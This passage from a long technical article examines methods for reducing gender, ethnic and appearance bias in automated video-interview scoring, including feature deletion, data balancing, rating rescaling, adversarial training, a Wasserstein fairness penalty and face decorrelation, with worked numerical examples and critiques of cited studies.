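Deleting the features that reveal gender left about 3,760 of the 5,650 word features, 8 of the 125 voice features and apparently none of the 250 picture features. A few picture features probably survived, because a picture model with no inputs could not have reached the reported correlation of 0.07. Either way, almost all the features left in the combined model were word features, and a third of the original word features were gone.

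The original words model had the same adverse impact ratio as the repaired model, 0.87, and its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings, at 0.45 compared with 0.38. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, the top tenth chosen by the words model would have ratings averaging 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.67 for the top tenth chosen by the repaired model.

Booth and colleagues still prefer the models with the features deleted, partly because those models no longer reveal gender. After deletion, the combined model was also equally accurate for women and men, whereas before, its correlation with the ratings was 0.09 higher for women. For the original words model, the gap was only 0.04. With 262 people of each gender, sampling error alone gives such gaps a standard deviation of about 0.07, so closing them is a weak reason to give up accuracy.

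An AUROC near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the remaining features contain no information about gender. It shows that this kind of random forest, trained on a few hundred people, couldn't predict gender better than chance, but a model trained on far more transcripts might. The team chose which features to delete and measured the result on the same people, so gender may also be easier to predict for new candidates.

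The procedure removes features based only on how well they predict gender, regardless of whether they matter for the job. If women smile more than men, it will remove smiling even for a hotel reception job. HireVue's rule was narrower and kept features that predicted job performance well. Deletion could also keep a feature that reflects a dark room or a pair of glasses, if these are equally common among men and women. It removed such effects here only because it deleted nearly every picture feature.

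### The ratio a lottery would produce

The picture model's ratio rose from 0.52 to 0.80 after deletion, but the model then chose candidates only about as well as random selection would.

The adverse impact ratio can never exceed 1, so an imbalance in either direction lowers it. If a lottery selected a tenth of 524 people, or 52, the number of women selected would average 26, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. A split of 24 to 28 gives a ratio of 0.86, and a split of 22 to 30 gives 0.73. Across all lotteries, the ratio would average about 0.82, and nearly half would produce a ratio below the 0.8 threshold.

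The stripped picture model had almost no information left, so it selected people more or less at random and got the ratio that random selection produces. The stripped voice model is similar, with a correlation of 0.11 and a ratio of 0.85.

The same comparison weakens the finding that combining all three inputs reduces fairness. At a ratio of 0.76, the less selected gender gets 22 or 23 of the 52 places, and a lottery would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 30 about 31% of the time. At a ratio of 0.87, that gender gets about 24 places, so removing the features moved one or two places from one gender to the other.

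The original picture model's result is harder to attribute to chance. Its ratio of 0.52 corresponds to a split of about 18 to 34, which would occur in only about 3% of lotteries. Booth and colleagues don't report which gender it favoured. The ratio was below 0.8 in 99 of the 100 trials, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every trial used the same people. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that results would vary more in other studies.

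Their companion study, *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, has a similar result. It used 511 students without matching men and women. Selecting the top tenth by human rating gave a ratio of 1.0, while selecting by a model that used all three inputs gave 0.70, in favour of women. The difference is about four places out of 51, again small enough to be due to chance. The participants may also overlap with those in the larger study.

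Booth and colleagues did not test words and voice together without the picture, so they can't show that the picture caused the combined model's lower ratio. The picture is a more likely cause than the voice, since the voice model had the same ratio as the words model. The evidence that the picture added little accuracy is stronger, so the case for dropping it depends more on how little accuracy an employer would lose than on proof of harm.

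### Choosing plausible features in advance

A developer can also decide which features make sense to use before training begins. Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, tried this at Aspiring Minds, the Indian assessment company whose interviews the Brookings researchers later used. They had 5,845 recorded answers from 810 job seekers, about half in India and most of the rest in Britain and the United States. At least five raters scored each answer for positive emotion, confidence and engagement.

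Software measured 17 facial muscle movements and six aspects of head position and rotation. Five experts in organisational psychology then decided which of these could plausibly signal each quality. Raised corners of the lips, for example, could indicate positive emotion, but puckered lips could not. The model for each quality could use only the facial features the experts had chosen for it.

To further limit accidental patterns, the team described each movement over time with 11 numbers, such as how often it rose sharply, and combined them into a single value. For each score, they used one formula for all the movements that the experts expected to raise it and another for those the experts expected to lower it.

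Singhania and colleagues compared this approach with a deep neural network that could use any pattern in the face. Both models also used the voice, but not the words.

| Quality | Expert-guided model: correlation with ratings | Deep network: correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Confidence | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Engagement | 0.68 | 0.66 |

They argue that a developer should prefer the simpler model when it is about as accurate, because it has fewer chances to pick up irrelevant patterns. They therefore used it to score confidence and engagement. They used the deep network for positive emotion, partly because the simpler model's positive emotion scores matched the ratings of engagement as closely as the ratings of positive emotion.

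Expert selection can exclude irrelevant features that deletion would miss. No psychologist would choose the brightness of the wall as a sign of confidence, whether or not it differs between men and women. But the experts reviewed only the facial features, because a person could not judge what the nearly 2,000 voice measurements meant. The expert-guided confidence model depended mostly on these unreviewed voice features. Scrambling them lowered its correlation with the ratings by 0.26, while scrambling the facial features lowered it by only 0.03.

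Approved features can also carry appearance, as when a beard hides part of a smile, and the study didn't test for this.

For the models they chose, Singhania and colleagues found mostly small differences in error between men and women and between ethnic groups. They don't report the same comparison for the models they rejected, so the study doesn't show that expert selection made the scores fairer. They measured error against human ratings, so a model that reproduced those ratings exactly, including any prejudice in them, would have no error.

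In a simulation that rejected the bottom third of candidates, women passed at 1.16 times the men's rate, and the other ethnic groups passed at 0.90 to 1.08 times the white candidates' rate. A lenient cut-off makes any gap look smaller, which may partly explain why these ratios are much better than the 0.52 for the picture model in the mock interviews. For example, if the average scores of two equally large groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, rejecting the bottom third gives a ratio of 0.90, while selecting only the top tenth gives 0.70.

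The scores also correlated with interviewers' decisions at three companies, with coefficients from 0.10 to 0.52. Those interviewers could see the candidates too, and the researchers left a comparison with job performance to future work.

### Does the picture add anything?

Other research supports leaving the picture out, as HireVue did. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models to predict three measures of cognitive ability from mock interviews. Words predicted them best, and adding voice or picture didn't improve the predictions. The study has the advantage of including ability tests among its measures, since their scores don't depend on what a rater thinks of a candidate's face.

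Newer models do gain some accuracy from the picture. In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) tested a system on recorded interview answers rated on 12 qualities. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.541 with all inputs, 0.490 without the picture and 0.439 without the words. The picture therefore added about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for voice and picture together in the mock interviews. However, the test set held only about 30 people, so the gain is uncertain, and the researchers didn't test whether it disadvantaged any group.

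*AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared many models on interviews with 646 people who applied for a fictional management traineeship. The best models used several kinds of input but only modestly outperformed those that used text alone.

*EMMR* (2026) found that raw video gave unstable results by itself but helped once a model had described the candidate's visible emotions in words. Adding these descriptions to the transcript cut the mean squared error from 0.287 to 0.246 on one dataset and from 0.318 to 0.217 on another. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions would rule out this method for hiring there.

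When adding the picture improves a model's agreement with human ratings, the improvement may partly reflect the raters' preferences for certain faces. An employer who wants to keep the picture would therefore need to show that it improves predictions of job performance.

### What a transcript still reveals

A candidate's words can indicate gender even without the picture. In the mock interviews, they predicted it with an AUROC of 0.73, and reducing this to chance required removing a third of the word features. Words also reflect schooling. In Zhang and colleagues' data, education accounted for about 4% of the variation in recruiters' overall ratings and gender for about 2%, after allowing for other demographic differences. Some of these differences may be relevant to a management job, but a model trained on the ratings could learn them from vocabulary whether or not they are.

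*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between countries. The researchers removed names and places from interview transcripts of 99 Indian and 95 mostly British job seekers, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old, to rate them from 1 to 5. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower hireability scores. After they allowed for sentence length, vocabulary and readability, the gap was still 0.44 points.

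This doesn't prove that the models were biased. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. Everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language. Rao and colleagues had no independent measure of the quality of the answers, so they couldn't distinguish prejudice against Indian English from a real difference between the groups.

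To isolate the effect of names, the researchers added names that signalled different genders, castes and regions to 50 of the Indian transcripts and left the rest of the text unchanged. Caste and region had no significant effect, and a small effect of gender disappeared in follow-up comparisons. Removing names may therefore achieve little, especially since the larger gap appeared in transcripts without names.

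A vendor could at least keep candidates' looks out of the training ratings by giving raters only the transcripts.

### When the software mishears

A scorer that uses only words depends heavily on the transcript. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major speech recognition systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and warns that this can bias hiring. *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which commercial systems misrecognised speakers of African American Vernacular English at nearly twice the rate of white speakers.

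These errors don't necessarily change interview scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, used four automatic methods and one human method to transcribe two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They trained and tested scoring models on each set of transcripts. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly every comparison by sex, ethnicity and whether English was the speaker's first language. But the errors caused no meaningful bias in the scores, either in group averages or in how closely the scores matched human ratings.

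One possible reason is that a long interview gives the software many chances to pick up what matters. Suppose two candidates each mention working with colleagues ten times, and each mention adds 0.02 points. If the software misses one mention by the first candidate and two by the second, their scores differ by only 0.02 points.

The loss grows with the error rate. If the transcription software misses half of the mentions, as it might for D.K., the Deaf applicant at Intuit, the candidate loses 0.10 points, and may lose much more if the scorer has to follow an argument. Hickman, Langer and colleagues didn't compare deaf with hearing speakers, so their reassuring result doesn't extend to someone like D.K. An employer could have a person transcribe such a candidate's answers before the software scores them.

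## Training a scorer to ignore a known group

Booth and colleagues tried to remove gender bias by deleting features, but this also made the scorer much less accurate. A developer can instead keep the features and change how the model learns from them. The methods below use each training candidate's group, such as male or female, to narrow the gap between groups. The finished scorer doesn't need a new candidate's group as input.

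The developer still needs those labels for training. European law makes ethnicity labels harder to collect than sex labels, and American law is unsettled on how far developers may use such labels in training. In a thesis on hiring tests, Hilliard (2025) found that bias corrections from computer science can conflict with equal opportunity law.

### Giving rarer groups more weight

Data balancing makes each example from a rare group count for more during training. The usual weight is

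*weight* = *n* / (*K* × *n_c*)

where *n* is the number of examples, *K* is the number of groups and *n_c* is the number of examples from the candidate's own group. Mohamed and Schuller (2022), in *Normalise for Fairness*, applied it to 8,000 First Impressions clips, of which 6,870 showed white speakers, 847 African-American speakers and 283 Asian speakers. The weights are 0.39, 3.1 and 9.4, so each group has the same total influence.

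Balancing can help if a model makes larger errors on a group because it has few examples of that group to learn from. It can't remove a preference in the ratings, because a model that can tell men from women will still predict each group's average rating, however much weight the men's clips carry.

Yan, Huang and Soleymani (2020) tried balancing on the First Impressions dataset in *Mitigating Biases in Multimodal Personality Assessment*, using the sound and picture but not the words. Balancing made the model's accuracy only slightly more equal across groups. They also found that sound and picture had different patterns of bias, and that combining them added more bias.

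Balancing by race did no better when Mohamed and Schuller tried it. Accuracy, which the competition defined as 100% minus the average error, fell from 91.6% to 91.3% for African-American speakers and stayed at 92.6% for Asian speakers. Only 48 of the test clips were of Asian speakers, so the figure for them is uncertain.

### The adversarial game

Adversarial learning uses three networks. An encoder turns the recording into a representation, a scorer computes the hireability score from the representation, and an adversary guesses the candidate's group from the same representation. The adversary learns to guess as well as it can. The encoder and scorer learn to minimise

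*scoring error* − *λ* × *adversary's error*

The minus sign means the encoder's objective improves when the adversary predicts the group poorly. The developer chooses *λ*, which controls the tradeoff between scoring accuracy and hiding the group.

Suppose the encoder could produce either of two representations. One keeps the pitch of the voice, which gives a scoring error of 0.010 but lets the adversary guess gender well, with an error of 0.30. The other drops pitch, which raises the scoring error to 0.012 and the adversary's error to 0.69, the value for a coin flip between two groups. If *λ* is 0.01, keeping pitch gives a total of 0.010 − 0.0030 = 0.0070 and dropping it gives 0.012 − 0.0069 = 0.0051, so the encoder drops pitch. If *λ* is 0.001, the totals are 0.0097 and 0.0113, so the encoder keeps it.

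Yan, Huang and Soleymani also tested this method, and later papers give conflicting impressions of how well it worked. *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* (Putra, Azizah and colleagues, 2024) credits Yan and colleagues' system with an accuracy of 0.92 and a difference of only 0.002 between the groups' selection rates. That accuracy is probably on the competition's scale, where predicting the average for every clip scores about 0.88. But according to Mohamed and Schuller, the adversarial models barely beat such a constant guess, so the 0.92 probably belongs to another version of the system.

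A model that gives nearly everyone the same score is of little use to an employer, and it may also be unfair. If all its scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51 but women's are slightly higher, an employer who invites the top tenth will invite mostly women.

Mohamed and Schuller ran their own comparison, with speakers kept apart when they tuned the models. They also tested a correction that changes the training ratings. It replaces each rating with

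*new rating* = *M* + *S* × (*y* − *m*) / *s*

where *y* is the original rating, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation for the speaker's own group, and *M* and *S* are those for everyone. Suppose women average 0.52, men average 0.48 and the overall mean is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15 throughout. A woman rated 0.60 and a man rated 0.56 both get 0.58. Knowing the speaker's gender no longer helps the model to predict the average rating, so it has little reason to learn it.

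Booth and colleagues rescaled the input features, so the employer had to know each new candidate's gender. Rescaling the ratings instead requires knowing gender only for the training data.

| Correction for gender | Accuracy for men (%) | Accuracy for women (%) | Correlation of interview score with being female |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 91.8 | 0.09 |
| Balancing | 91.4 | 91.6 | Similar to no correction |
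| Adversary | 91.3 | 91.5 | Similar to no correction |
| Rescaled ratings | 91.6 | 91.8 | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.09 here means women scored about 0.18 standard deviations above men. Rescaling the ratings cut the correlation to about 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The adversarial model in the table kept most of the accuracy and most of the gender gap. One likely reason is that Mohamed and Schuller chose the settings that best predicted the ratings, which tends to select a small *λ*. But in their plot of the other settings they tried, every adversarial model either predicted poorly or still favoured a group. Their adversary had only one layer and their encoder two, so the experiment is weaker evidence against larger adversarial systems.

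Rescaling assumes that the groups deserve the same average. If one group really gave better answers, the method would erase that difference along with the raters' prejudice. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a gap between groups comes from better answers or from prejudice.

### A correction for gender leaves race untouched

The rescaled ratings also show that correcting for one group can leave a gap for another. Correcting for gender left the interview score's correlation with being African-American unchanged at −0.13. African-American speakers scored about 0.4 standard deviations below everyone else.

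Rescaling by race instead reduced this correlation to −0.06 but left women's advantage at 0.10. Rescaling by both gave correlations of 0.01 for women and −0.05 for African-American speakers. Mohamed and Schuller say the leakage was almost totally eliminated, but they counted a correlation as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. In 2,000 independent clips, chance would produce a correlation as strong as −0.06 less than 1% of the time, so nearly half of the racial gap may have remained.

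Combining gender with three racial labels creates six groups, and some are very small. The training data contained 82 clips of Asian men and 3,570 of white women. If a developer balances the six groups, one clip of an Asian man counts as much as about 44 clips of white women, so a few speakers can strongly influence what the model learns.

Emerson, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested ready-made corrections from Fairlearn, an open-source software library, on 233 videos labelled for how confident the speaker seemed. They considered gender, race, accent and age, and corrections improved the results for each. But with so few videos, some of the groups must have been small.

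### Fairness before anyone knows the cut-off

Employers set their own cut-offs, so a vendor can't know in advance at which score the groups' pass rates need to be equal. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Learning in Automatic Video Interview Assessment* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) therefore tries to reduce the gap between those rates at all possible cut-offs.

They measure it by averaging the difference between the two groups' pass rates over every cut-off from 0 to 1, and call this average the strong pairwise demographic disparity. Suppose four women score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and four men score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

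| Cut-off | Women who pass | Men who pass | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 25 points across 60% of the range and zero elsewhere, so the average is 15 points.

A simpler calculation gives the same answer. It pairs the highest-scoring woman with the highest-scoring man, the next woman with the next man, and so on, and then averages the differences. The differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the average is 0.15. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores, the smallest average change that would make one group's scores match the other's.

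The two calculations agree because the range of cut-offs that separate a pair is as long as the difference between its two scores. For example, the top pair has scores of 0.8 and 0.7, so a cut-off separates them only if it lies between 0.7 and 0.8, which is a tenth of the full range.

At any given cut-off, all the separated pairs favour the same group. Suppose the cut-off separates the second pair in the woman's favour. Then at least two women pass and at most one man does. For another pair to favour the man, more men than women would have to pass, which is impossible here. Separated pairs therefore never cancel out, and the gap in pass rates is the number of separated pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Averaging this gap over all cut-offs adds up the lengths of the stretches and divides by the number of pairs, as the simpler calculation does.

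In symbols, with *τ* for the cut-off and *W* for the distance,

*W* = ∫₀¹ |*P*(woman's score > *τ*) − *P*(man's score > *τ*)| d*τ*

The same result holds for groups of any size, because each side measures the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions.

### Adding the distance to the training error

Kim and colleagues train the encoder and scorer to minimise

*mean squared error* + *λ* × *W*

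In the main experiments, *λ* is 0.02, so the distance of 0.15 in the example above adds 0.003 to the training error. Closing the gap completely therefore lowers the total only if it raises the mean squared error by less than 0.003. A higher *λ* makes the groups' scores more similar but usually lowers their correlation with the human ratings.

The model also has an adversary that guesses gender. For each small batch of candidates, the procedure has three steps:

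1. The encoder and scorer change to reduce the scoring error and the distance between men's and women's scores.
2. The adversary changes to guess gender more accurately from the representation.
3. The encoder changes in the direction that makes those guesses worse.

The penalty acts on the final scores, while the adversary acts on the representation. Their effects can differ because gender may be predictable from the representation even if men and women get the same range of scores.

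Calculating the distance takes little compute because the software only has to sort the scores. But the pairing works only if a batch contains equal numbers of men and women. Kim and colleagues say that every batch does, but their published procedure also allows unequal batches. In those, it compares only as many people from each group as the smaller group contains. With 40 women and 24 men, it would pair the men with the 24 lowest-scoring women and leave out the other 16, so the result would not be the Wasserstein distance.

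### The Korean interviews and the skewed training sets

Kim and colleagues tested their method on Korean-language interviews with more than 3,000 people. Each candidate had up to 90 seconds to answer a set question. Three interview experts, each with at least 20 years of experience, scored how strongly they would recommend hiring the person, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Genesis Laboratory, a company in Seoul, employed two of the five authors and partly funded the work.

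They also used First Impressions. For both datasets, the model received the words, the sound and 30 frames from each video. The software cropped each frame to the face, so a bookshelf in the background could not affect the score, though glasses or a beard still could.

To test the method on unfair data, the researchers skewed the training sets by removing some men with scores of at least 0.5 and some women with lower scores. In the mildest version, high-scoring women outnumbered high-scoring men by two to one, and low-scoring men outnumbered low-scoring women by the same ratio. The other versions used ratios of three and four to one. The researchers did not change the test data, in which men and women had similar scores.

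They compared their model with one that had no correction, one trained on balanced data, one that used only an adversary, and two that used other measures of the distance between groups. Theirs had the smallest gender gaps on both datasets. On the Korean interviews, as the training data became more skewed, its rank correlation with the experts' scores fell by less than 0.02 and its average gap in pass rates rose by less than one percentage point. The other methods deteriorated more.

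In the First Impressions training set with a ratio of four to one, the average gap between men and women was 7.6 points. A model trained on that set, apparently without correction, learned the gap and applied it to new people. Its average gap on the test clips was 7.8 points, although the human ratings of those clips were similar for men and women.

Kim and colleagues also tried the distance penalty without the adversary. On the Korean interviews, this version agreed best with the experts. Adding the adversary narrowed the gender gap on both datasets and improved agreement with the ratings on First Impressions.

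On the Korean interviews, the corrected model predicted the experts' scores better than the uncorrected one, which the researchers describe as contrary to conventional wisdom. This is less surprising given the experiment's design, in which women usually scored higher in the training data but not in the test data. The uncorrected model learned to predict higher scores for women, which caused errors on the test data that the corrected model avoided by ignoring gender. In ordinary use, the same raters would mark both the training and the test interviews, so if they favoured women, a model that ignored gender would agree with them less.

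Kim and colleagues skewed the training set by changing which people were in it, but they didn't change anyone's score. A rater prejudiced against men would instead give them lower scores for the same answers. The method should also narrow the resulting gap between men and women, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would restore the score each man deserved.

### A testbed with known bias

Researchers can check individual scores only if they know what those scores would have been without bias, which is possible with invented candidates. A team at the Autonomous University of Madrid created a set of them, called FairCVtest, for *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023). Each applicant has a face picture, a name, a short biography and typical CV information. The team then gave the applicants scores deliberately biased by gender and ethnicity.

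Suppose an applicant's qualifications merit a score of 0.70 and the team deducts 0.10 because she is a woman. A model trained on the biased scores should learn to give her 0.60 if it can detect her gender. A successful correction would restore her score to 0.70. In real interviews, nobody knows what the unbiased score would be.

Models trained on these applicants extracted gender and ethnicity from the pictures and text and used them to reproduce the bias. Peña and colleagues tested a correction based on SensitiveNets, a method originally designed to protect privacy. It starts from a face-recognition network, which learns to give similar representations to two pictures of the same person and different ones to pictures of different people. SensitiveNets adds a penalty when a detector can identify gender or ethnicity from the representation. Peña and colleagues report that removing this information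 can produce fair decisions even when the training scores are biased.

FairCVtest shows that the method can undo a bias that depends on gender or ethnicity in a known way. Human raters' biases are less regular, since raters may mark down only older women, or react to an accent and a face together. FairCVtest also uses still pictures and written text instead of recorded answers.

### What a weak adversary misses

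An adversary that guesses no better than chance may be too weak to find the pattern. The same could be true of the random forest that Booth and colleagues used to check for gender information.

Suppose one number in the representation is close to 0 for every man, close to −1 for half of the women and close to +1 for the other half. A single-layer adversary, like the one Mohamed and Schuller used, can learn only that a higher number means the person is more likely, or less likely, to be a woman. Neither is true here, so it treats the two sexes as equally likely. A network with two layers can learn that numbers far from 0 indicate a woman, and so predict everyone's sex correctly.

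Kim and colleagues' two-layer adversary would find this pattern but could miss a more complicated one. It also learned in steps a tenth the size of the scorer's, because guessing gender was the easier task. A slow-learning adversary may lag behind an encoder that keeps changing how it represents gender.

To check their result, they compressed the representations to two dimensions and compared the average positions of men and women with similar scores. The averages were closer than with the other methods. But two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart, as in the example, where both averages are 0. A better check would freeze the encoder after training, train several new and larger adversaries on its output, and test them on people whose data was not used to train any of the networks.

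A single-layer scorer couldn't use the pattern in the example either. But a more powerful scorer could, if the vendor later trains one on the same representation, for instance to predict a new competency, without repeating the correction.

### A small average gap can hide a large one

Suppose 100 women all score 0.62 and 100 men all score 0.60. The Wasserstein distance is 0.02, so the gap in pass rates, averaged across all cut-offs from 0 to 1, is two percentage points. But if the employer sets the cut-off at 0.61, every woman passes and every man fails.

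The skewed First Impressions data show the same problem less starkly. In the set with a ratio of four to one, if about half of the clips scored at least 0.5, 80% of the women and 20% of the men would pass at a cut-off of 0.5, a gap of 60 points. Kim and colleagues report an average gap of only 7.6 points across cut-offs. The spread of the original scores suggests that the average should be nearer 14, still far below 60. The average is low because it includes cut-offs such as 0.1, which nearly everyone passes, and 0.9, which nearly everyone fails. An employer with many applicants and a few places would not choose a cut-off of 0.1 and could not fill its places with a cut-off of 0.9.

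A vendor can report the pass rates at each plausible cut-off alongside the average. If employers usually invite between a tenth and a third of applicants, the vendor could also apply the penalty only to that part of the range.

The penalty has another weakness when employers select a fixed share of applicants. Suppose women average 0.60 and men 0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model moves every score halfway towards 0.55, the averages become 0.575 and 0.525. The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but the candidates stay in the same order, so an employer who takes the top tenth will invite the same people.

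The squared error discourages the model from squeezing scores towards the middle, because squeezed scores fit the ratings less well. But small batches can encourage squeezing, because the groups' scores will differ by chance. Even if men's and women's scores have identical distributions with a standard deviation of 0.15, a batch of 64 men and 64 women will show a distance of about 0.03, which the model can reduce by squeezing all the scores together. Adverse impact ratios for the top tenth or top third would show whether a correction had changed who gets invited.

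### Equal scores for men and women, but not for plain people

A correction for gender can miss a bonus for good looks, just as comparing men's and women's pass rates can miss a penalty for glasses. Suppose all answers are equally good, but the raters add 0.06 for good looks, and half of the men and half of the women are good-looking. There is no gender gap for balancing to correct, and rescaling the ratings by gender leaves them unchanged. The Wasserstein distance between men's and women's scores is zero. An adversary trained to predict gender doesn't push the scorer to ignore looks, because good looks are equally common in both sexes and don't help predict gender.

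The First Impressions ratings contain such a preference. HireVue's *The Impact of First Impressions on Hiring*, the vendor's analysis of the dataset, suggests that attractiveness is probably the strongest trend in the ratings.

A scorer can do well on a test of gender fairness even if it measures only attractiveness. In an additional experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity pictures, to predict whether a face had the label "attractive", and applied their correction for gender and then for age. The correction narrowed the gap between the groups more than the other methods they tested, while keeping reasonable accuracy.

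The same techniques could in principle target looks directly. A developer could label training candidates as attractive or plain, then either penalise the distance between the two groups' scores or train an adversary to guess the label. In the example above, closing that gap would remove the raters' bonus.

The labels would be much less reliable than labels for gender, as the coding of the ETS interviews showed. If a fifth of the labels in each of two equally large groups are wrong, the measured gap is only 60% of the real one. A real gap of 0.06 would appear as 0.036, so a developer might set the penalty too low or stop correcting too early.

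Splitting people into attractive and plain also ignores differences within each group. The scorer could give both groups the same distribution of scores and still favour the most attractive people in each. Glasses are easier to label, but correcting for them doesn't correct for headscarves, scars or the wall behind the candidate, each of which would need its own labels.

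## Training without group labels

Balancing, rescaling and the usual adversarial training all require a group label for every training candidate. Employers often don't have these labels, and European law makes ethnicity labels hard to collect. Two methods for video interviews work without them. Face decorrelation trains a scorer to discard information that identifies the candidate's face. Adversarially reweighted learning gives more weight in training to candidates whose ratings the scorer predicts poorly.

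The two methods serve different purposes. Suppose every answer is worth 0.70, but raters deduct 0.10 from plain-looking candidates, who make up half of all candidates. If face decorrelation works perfectly, the scorer can't detect who is plain-looking, so its best prediction is 0.65 for everyone. If reweighting works perfectly, the scorer matches every rating and gives plain-looking candidates 0.60 and the others 0.70.

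### Hiding the face from the scorer

*Don't Judge Me by My Face* (Hemamou et al., 2021) develops face decorrelation for asynchronous video interviews. Hemamou completed a doctorate on such interviews the same year in collaboration with the company EasyRecrue.

The method is a variant of adversarial training. A main network turns the recording into a representation and computes the hireability score from it. A separate face-recognition network converts a few frames of the interview into a list of numbers called a face embedding. The adversary is trained to predict the face embedding from the representation, while the main network is trained to score accurately and to make that prediction fail. The embedding takes the place of a label for sex or ethnicity. After training, the main network scores interviews without the adversary or the embeddings.

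Fabris and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the adversary tries to reconstruct the embedding, and its error is the average over all candidates of

[*d*(*r*) − *f*]²

where *r* is the representation, *f* is the face embedding and *d*(*r*) is the adversary's reconstruction. Take one number in the embedding that is +1 for half of the candidates and −1 for the rest. If the representation contains no information about it, the adversary's best guess is 0 and its error is 1. If the representation indicates the right value 80% of the time, the best guess is 0.6 or −0.6, and the error falls to 0.64. Training the main network pushes the error back towards 1.

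The second version, negative sampling, works like a police line-up. The adversary compares the representation with the candidate's own face and with other candidates' faces. The probability that it assigns to the right face is

*P*(own face) = e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*sₙ*))

where *s*₁ is the similarity between the representation and the candidate's own face, and the other values are the similarities to the other faces. With three faces and similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probability is 67%. If the main network hides the face completely, the similarities carry no information and the adversary can do no better than one in three.

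The line-up should expose small details better than reconstruction error does. Suppose the embedding has 500 equally variable numbers, and a beard affects only five of them. A representation that reveals only those five lowers the reconstruction error by 1%, so training does little to make the main network hide the beard. But if 8 of the 64 people in a line-up have beards, the same information raises the chance of finding a bearded candidate's face from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8.

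A feature that many people share is less useful for picking out the speaker's face. In a line-up of 64 faces with the same mix of people as First Impressions, knowing that the speaker is a woman narrows the choice to about 35, while knowing that the speaker is white narrows it only to 55. For most candidates, training therefore pushes the network less strongly to remove information about ethnicity than about sex.

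### What a face embedding contains

Face decorrelation can remove only what the embedding contains. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) reports that face-recognition embeddings contain information about gender and ethnicity even though nobody trains the networks to detect them. *FairCal* (2021) sorted embeddings from FaceNet, a face-recognition network, into 100 clusters without using any labels. One cluster contained Indian men with moustaches and another Indian men without facial hair. Others contained white women with blond hair and young Asian women with dark hair.

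Hiding the embedding should therefore hide more than the categories in discrimination law. This method comes closest to removing the effect of appearance in general among the ways to correct a scorer that still uses the picture. It could reduce a penalty for a moustache or an unusual face shape even if the developer never thought to test for that penalty.

But face recognition has to work despite daily changes in a person's looks, so a good network gives a woman nearly the same embedding with and without her glasses. The glasses therefore hardly help the adversary find her face, and training does little to make the main network hide them. The same applies to make-up, lighting and perhaps a headscarf. Glasses and darker pictures were among the changes that shifted Retorio's scores in the Bavarian test, so a scorer could pass a face line-up and still fail that test.

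Cropping each frame to the face, as Kim and colleagues did with the Korean interviews, removes most of the candidate's clothing and the room behind them. In *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews*, Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues point out that people often record at home, where their surroundings might signal a protected status.

Training tends to suppress information about vocal pitch, because a high-pitched voice helps the adversary pick out a woman's face. A regional accent shared by people of every appearance doesn't help the adversary, so it remains. The method may also suppress useful information. If women give more concrete examples in their answers, that habit helps the adversary too, so training can suppress it even if it matters for the job.

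### How well face decorrelation worked

Hemamou and colleagues didn't use gender and ethnicity labels in training, but they needed them to check their method. According to Fabris and colleagues, both versions made gender and ethnicity about as hard to recover from the representation as adversaries trained on those labels did. This doesn't show that all the information was removed, since a label-based adversary can also leave patterns that a stronger network would find.

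The effect on who gets selected was smaller. The adverse impact ratio improved for very unfair models that used the picture, but changed little for fairer models based on words or sound. Fabris and colleagues see the same pattern in other methods that hide sensitive information. This makes sense because a scorer that hardly uses gender will give much the same scores once gender is hidden. An employer that scores only words would probably gain little from face decorrelation.

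Some loss of agreement with biased ratings is a sign that the correction worked. In the example with plain-looking candidates, the corrected scorer gives everyone 0.65, which differs from every rating by 0.05. But a drop could also mean that the method removed something relevant to the job.

A vendor can partly check the method without group labels by testing a new, larger adversary on line-ups of 100 new people. If that adversary finds the right face 5% of the time instead of the 1% expected by chance, the representation still contains some information about looks. Like the method, this test can miss information about glasses.

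Face embeddings can identify people, so European and Illinois rules on biometric data may apply to them. A vendor that uses them to avoid collecting ethnicity data still has to process another kind of sensitive data.

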